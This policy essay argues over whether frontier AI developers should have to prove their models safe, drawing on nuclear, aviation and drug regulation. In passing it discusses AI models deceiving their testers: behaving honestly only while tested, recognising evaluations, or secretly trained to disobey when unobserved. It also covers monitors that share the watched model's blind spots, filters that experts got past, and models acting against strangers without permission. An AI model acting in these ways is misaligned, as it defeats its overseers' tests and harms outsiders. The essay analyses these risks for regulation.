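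Tools like this can help investigators find out why a model misbehaved and catch some warning signs that the model never writes down. They are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence.

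Developers cannot yet use interpretability to show that a model has no dangerous tendencies. That would require something close to a complete account of how the model works, which the main research teams have made a lower priority. In December 2025, Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from full reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. So if a readout reveals a plan to deceive the user, the developer has a good reason to hold the model back, but a clean readout is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

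Even an accurate readout can mislead, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. Before relying on a readout, a developer needs to know how often it misses the problem it is supposed to detect. The developer can train a known fault into a copy of the model and check whether the readout reveals it, though faults that arise by accident may look different inside the model.

### What reactors and AI have in common

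Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compared frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. They concluded that nuclear power was the most direct parallel, mainly because both industries could cause more damage than they could ever pay for. They acknowledged that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown. This seriously weakens the comparison as a way to calculate risk, but matters less for deciding who should have to produce the evidence.

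Common-cause failure applies to AI almost unchanged. Identical copies make testing easier, but they share every flaw. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another is in much the same position as a plant that adds a third identical pump. When Anthropic uses Claude to search its transcripts, Claude might overlook the same things it overlooks when it acts. A different model, or a person checking a random sample, would give more independent protection.

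Like a fault tree, an AI safety case can omit a type of accident that nobody thought of. AISI's staff specialise in dangerous AI behaviour, yet they routinely gave models internet access in cybersecurity tests until the July incident.

In both industries, the company holds most of the evidence and has reasons not to examine the unfavourable parts closely. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. They worry that the same could happen with models that AI companies use internally for long periods, where outsiders cannot see the results.

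Developers of the most capable models are also in a similar position to Fermi 1's owners, who started building before experiments had shown whether such a reactor could run safely. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and called for research into new safety techniques.

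## The argument for placing the burden on AI developers

Fermi 1's owners still had to show that their reactor was safe before they could run it. AI developers have no such duty. The argument for giving them one has five premises:

1. Frontier AI could severely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer can produce evidence about safety more cheaply than anyone else.
3. An adequate demonstration of safety is possible.
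4. A regulator can judge whether the demonstration is adequate.
5. Wrongly refusing a safe system costs less than wrongly allowing a dangerous one.

If all five conditions hold, a developer should have to persuade a regulator that its system is safe enough before going ahead. The requirement amounts to a ban if no adequate demonstration is possible, and it produces paperwork or arbitrary refusals if nobody can judge the demonstration.

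### Early versions of the argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for regulating frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The paper, whose 24 authors include some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, presents licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. It warns against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

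*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden on the developer. The regulator would name categories of risk and set a limit for each. The developer would have to present evidence that it stayed below every limit, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a procedure modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation to start a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment for each. The developer could release the model only if the results met every requirement.

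Later writers kept the idea but disagreed about the pace. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a system in which developers make a safety case before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving to such a system gradually, starting with a simple duty to notify the government of large training runs.

By 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported approval regulation, according to Salvador. In 2026 their companies asked for less. Anthropic proposed in June that the government be able to block AI deployments, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would limit this power to biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and automated AI research, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. An outside assessment would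 first have to find unacceptable risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misbehaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would not let the government's evaluator block a release.

### Harm to people who did not agree to it

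A cyberattack or an epidemic that an AI model helped to cause could harm people who never chose to use the model. The difficulty with the first premise is the word "could", because almost any general-purpose technology could contribute to a disaster, including ordinary computers, and nobody makes computer manufacturers prove that their products are safe against every use.

Some opponents of placing the burden on developers say the government should first have to show that the risk is real. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather make society more resilient and gather better evidence, and they are wary of licensing because it would concentrate AI in a few companies.

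Wasil and colleagues answer this objection mostly with expert opinion. They note that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Companies rarely describe their own products this way. But readers cannot check such a number the way they can check the amount of iodine in a reactor, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would call Anthropic's warnings a marketing ploy. The unauthorised attacks by models in mid-2026 are better evidence. They show that models can act against strangers without permission, though they do not show that models have caused severe harm.

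The objection conflates two questions: whether a class of activity is dangerous enough to need permission, and whether a particular system is safe. The burden of proof on the first reasonably falls on those who want the law. Congress settled the first question for reactors in 1954, before any commercial reactor had hurt anyone. Once the law covers the class, each applicant can bear the burden for its own system. For AI, the case for covering the class is good enough to justify collecting evidence and probably enough for some form of prior review of the strongest models. It is too weak to justify requiring a licence for every large model, because the estimates of harm are still mostly opinions.

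### Who can produce the evidence

The developer has the model's weights, training records and usage logs, and employs the staff who built it. A government that had to prove the model was dangerous would first need to get access to all of these.

The history of drug regulation shows that missing safety evidence can be cheap to obtain. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. A toxicity test would have cost the company very little, but, as Salvador recounts, nobody tested whether the medicine was poisonous until patients had died. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

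Placing the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to investigate whether its models are dangerous, because experiments it hasn't run count against it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if regulation starts only when a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to investigate them.

However, the developer is not always the cheapest source of evidence. The US government holds classified intelligence and expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, without which a company cannot easily judge how much its model would help a weapons programme. An applicant's evidence can also be dishonest, as the selected seismic waves at Hamaoka showed. The premise supports making the developer pay for the evidence and open its records, but there are still good reasons for somebody else to run some of the tests.

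### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Some critics say nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, so a law requiring one would effectively ban AI development. They add that a government unwilling to impose a ban would probably weaken the requirement. Developers might then submit thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could write, or prove something narrow that has little to do with safety.

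The argument for placing the burden on AI developers depends partly on the standard of proof. Reactor applicants must meet a standard of "reasonable assurance", which allows some remaining risk, rather than prove safety beyond reasonable doubt. Wasil and colleagues instead propose numerical limits for AI risks. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

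These limits need a unit of time. Suppose there are 20 frontier models in use, each exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the limit applies per year, the group would cause one such disaster in 5,000 years:

20 ÷ 100,000 = 1/5,000

If the limit applies per day, the same models would cause one about every 14 years. To show that it meets either limit, a developer would have to build its estimate from smaller claims.

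Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence that could support those claims:

- Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs, including its responses to people who try to make it misbehave.
- Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. For example, testers could prepare 100 models that behave identically, some of them secretly trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and see whether the developer's tools can pick those out.
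- Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the system, ideally with a mathematical guarantee of some safety property.

They also want evidence about the company, such as its security against theft and its plans for emergencies. But they concede that, as of 2024, research on model internals had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier models were rare. The tools have improved since then, but behavioural tests are still the main evidence.

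AI companies' own safety frameworks do not yet fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the company promises to deploy systems only if their safeguards "have proven effective". The paper gave the framework 10 percent for proof that the safeguards were sufficient and zero for outside verification.

So the third premise is true of only some models. The argument from inability works for a weak model, but for a model that can do the dangerous tasks, nobody has a demonstration that a sceptical engineer would find as convincing as the AP600 tests. A strict standard would keep such a model off the market for an unknown length of time.

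The NRC refused Oklo's application without banning reactors, and supporters of placing the burden on AI developers see no reason to be more lenient about ignorance of AI. The comparison is only partly fair, because Oklo could have searched for possible accidents with methods that other companies already used, while an AI developer may not know which experiment would satisfy the regulator. But an approval rule that didn't let the regulator refuse a poorly understood system would put little burden on anyone. The choice is between a standard low enough for today's strongest models to meet, which may protect the public very little, and a higher one that may block them for years.

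### Can a regulator judge the demonstration?

Salvador uses aviation to show that approval can work. Writing in 2024, he counted only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed 67 people. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious problem for his example. The FAA certified the plane in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and did not understand how a new flight-control system could push the nose down. Two crashes abroad then killed 346 people.

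An AI regulator would depend on companies at least as heavily. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop its testing methods with the firms it tests. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that the government could instead acquire the staff, methods and model access it needs. With roughly five frontier developers to cover, the Institute says, building government capacity for assessment might be faster than creating a private industry of assessors, and the assessment might be more independent.

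A regulator also needs a standard to judge against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unresolved problems how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare. Safety cases, which date from 1965 according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), do not specify how strong their arguments must be for a reviewer to accept them.

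Fixing the form of the evidence too early is also dangerous. It may be easier to train a model that does not deceive people than to detect deception in a finished one, since a capable model may behave honestly only while being tested. A regulator that accepted only behavioural tests would then push developers towards passing them and give no credit for a better training method.

What happens when a regulator misses a deadline matters as much as the regulator's expertise. Under the 1938 drug law, which Congress passed after the Massengill deaths, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug. If the FDA did not object, the company could sell the drug. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval. OpenAI's blueprint resembles the 1938 law because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models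 through under that rule, but would hold up safe ones if developers had to wait for its approval.

This premise would be the easiest to make true with more funding. It is doubtful at present, and a law based on it would give the public a false sense of security.

### The cost of each mistake

A dangerous model could do far more damage than a delay to a safe one. But that is not enough to establish the fifth premise, because a regulator may review many more safe models than dangerous ones, and the harm from delaying them could add up.

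Suppose one application in 1,000 is for a dangerous model, and the regulator catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly refuses 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 1,000 applications, it would refuse about 100 safe models to stop 0.8 dangerous ones:

(999 × 0.1) ÷ (1 × 0.8) ≈ 125

Review is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than 125 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If one model in ten is dangerous, the required ratio falls to about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but they show that the premise holds only if a dangerous release is harmful enough, compared with a wrong refusal, to make up for how much more common safe models are.

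Besides causing delay, a refusal may make a careful company lose ground to a careless one in another country. Rich companies can more easily afford to seek approval, so critics suspect that large developers want strict rules to protect their own position.

### What nuclear regulation cost

People usually cite nuclear power as a warning about these hidden harms. Opponents of strict licensing say it made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and that the coal killed many more people than reactor accidents would have.

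The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in 1990 that tightening regulation had roughly quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a US plant. He pointed out that by the late 1970s, a plant needed 41 percent more steel, 27 percent more concrete, 50 percent more piping and 36 percent more cable than one of the same output had in the early 1970s. These increases are much too small to explain a quadrupling, and Cohen attributed much of the rest to extra labour and to delays when the rules changed during construction.

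Later researchers attributed less of the rise in construction costs to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down US reactor construction costs and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, not from the reactor's hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. This method cannot fully separate the effect of regulation from other causes, because strict quality rules require more supervision.

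In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues collected data on 349 reactors and found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licensed its reactors. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that the figures left out interest during construction, which adds more to the cost of slow projects. South Korea is also a questionable model because quality certificates were forged there. Regulation clearly raised US costs, but no study shows that licensing itself, rather than unstable rules and poor management, caused most of the increase.

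The estimates of deaths from coal rest on firmer ground. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from power stations in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 2.8 for gas. They combined measurements of emissions with studies of how pollution affects death rates. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay would cost

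7.9 × 24.5 ≈ 190 lives if coal replaces it, or 7.9 × 2.8 ≈ 22 if gas does

For comparison, an accident that eventually killed 5,000 people and happened once in 10,000 reactor-years would cause an average of half a death per reactor each year. On these figures, refusing to license a sound reactor led to many more deaths than it prevented wherever coal took its place.

The result depends on the time and place. In 2023, Lucas Henneman and colleagues matched pollution from US coal plants with the death records of older Americans. They attributed about 43,000 deaths a year to coal from 1999 to 2007, and 1,600 in 2020. Dividing by the electricity produced gives about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and 2 in 2020. The rate fell because the remaining plants were much cleaner.

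The largest totals also depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have replaced it. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that efficiency and renewable energy could have replaced some of the nuclear power. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths if the rapid growth and falling costs of early nuclear power had continued. That is a very big assumption, since electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose in the 1970s regardless of what regulators did.

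Stephen Jarvis and colleagues tested this more directly in Germany, which closed reactors after Fukushima. They used detailed power station records to estimate which plants replaced the lost output, and in 2019 put the toll at about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Germany closed the reactors for political reasons, not because their operators had failed to demonstrate safety, but the study shows that losing working reactors can lead to more deaths.

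None of these studies subtracts the harm from accidents that regulation may have prevented, so they overstate the net harm of regulation. They still undermine the assumption that refusing approval is the safe choice. A regulator held responsible only for accidents will tend to ignore the people who die because it refused approval.

The harm done by delaying an AI model also depends on what people would use instead. Refusing a reactor could mean 40 years of coal, whereas customers waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. They go without the new model's improvements until it is released. That loss might be small for a better writing assistant, but large for a model that would speed up medical research or help defenders fix software before attackers exploit it. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for a model that could plausibly cause mass harm and has an adequate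 predecessor, and is a poor basis for holding back every new release.

### Rules between full licensing and none

A law can place part of the burden on developers without requiring them to get a regulator's approval. Suppose a company with $300 million in annual AI revenue spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. In 3,000 tests, the model never gave useful help with a biological weapon, but it recognised about half of them as tests. Outside experts got past its filters in two of 100 attempts and obtained answers that were partly wrong. Nobody has shown whether the model is dangerous or safe.

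| Rule | What the developer must do | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Publish the results, including the two failures | The company releases it |
| Duty to argue | Also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable | The company releases it, even if the explanation is poor |
| Rebuttable presumption | Overcome a presumption of danger that applies when filters fail a set test | It waits until the company shows that the answers were harmless or fixes the filters |
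| Staged burden | Provide stronger evidence as access widens | A few thousand vetted users get it first |
| Burden above a threshold | Demonstrate safety, but only if the law covers the company or model | It depends on the threshold |
| Full licensing | Persuade the regulator that it is safe enough | It stays off the market for now |

A duty to disclose requires the least from the regulator, but it helps only if somebody can act on the information. A duty to argue requires the company to explain how its tests support its conclusion, which gives critics reasoning they can challenge. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), Senate negotiators discussed a version of such a duty in September, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Its strength would depend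 on what the secretary could do if the proof was inadequate.

A rebuttable presumption is useful when experts agree on a warning sign but not on a full standard of safety. A law could also presume that a model is safe if the developer followed an approved standard, and the government would then have to show otherwise. In that case the imagined company could release its model.

The law can also phase in requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with notice of large training runs, then requiring a risk assessment or safety case, and eventually prior approval as the risks grow. This gives the regulator time to learn, but the law has to specify what triggers each new stage, or the later requirements may never take effect.

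Whether the imagined company is covered depends entirely on the thresholds. It is below both of California's limits, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover it, because the proposal applies to developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would look only at the company, not at the model's size. They give the example of a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model, outperformed many frontier models at coding even though it almost certainly fell below the proposed computing threshold. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each question. They also note that a rule about models would not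 cover a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff or several small models working together.

This objection applies to licensing models one by one, not to making developers demonstrate safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan include oversight as intensive as nuclear regulation among the options for regulating companies, but take no position on how strict it should be. Regulators could require a company to show that its security, testing and monitoring are good enough for everything it builds. That suits products that change every few weeks, but a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model, and a small company could one day build one without reaching the spending threshold for regulation. It is better to decide coverage by company, then require specific evidence when a covered company takes a step that greatly increases the risk.

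### Permission before training or before use

An approval rule that applies only to public release would not cover internal use, theft or attacks during testing. Salvador counts unapproved internal use among the main obstacles to enforcement, so he wants control to begin before training.

Before training, there is no model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to identify. Almost no developer could fully demonstrate safety to get the first permission. If a promising plan were enough, the permission would be the same kind of provisional approval as the Fermi 1 permit, with the same risk that money already spent would influence the later decision. Salvador expected a single training run to cost $1 billion by 2027.

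Requiring approval also raises a legal difficulty in the United States, where courts are suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the requirement could survive even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure would let developers challenge a decision. That argument is easier to make for a rule about securing and monitoring a dangerous system than for one that forbids research because its results are uncertain.

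The two permissions should therefore require different evidence. Before a very large training run, a developer can show how it will protect the weights, monitor the model and decide when to stop. It can demonstrate that the model is safe only after training, but it should do so before the model gets access to real systems, including the company's own. According to Lehane, OpenAI already requires an alignment evaluation before it widens internal use of a new model, although the company decides whether the model passes. Much of the evidence for the second permission would come from tests in a properly isolated environment, so the developer would have to run these tests before receiving that permission, after first showing that the isolation works.
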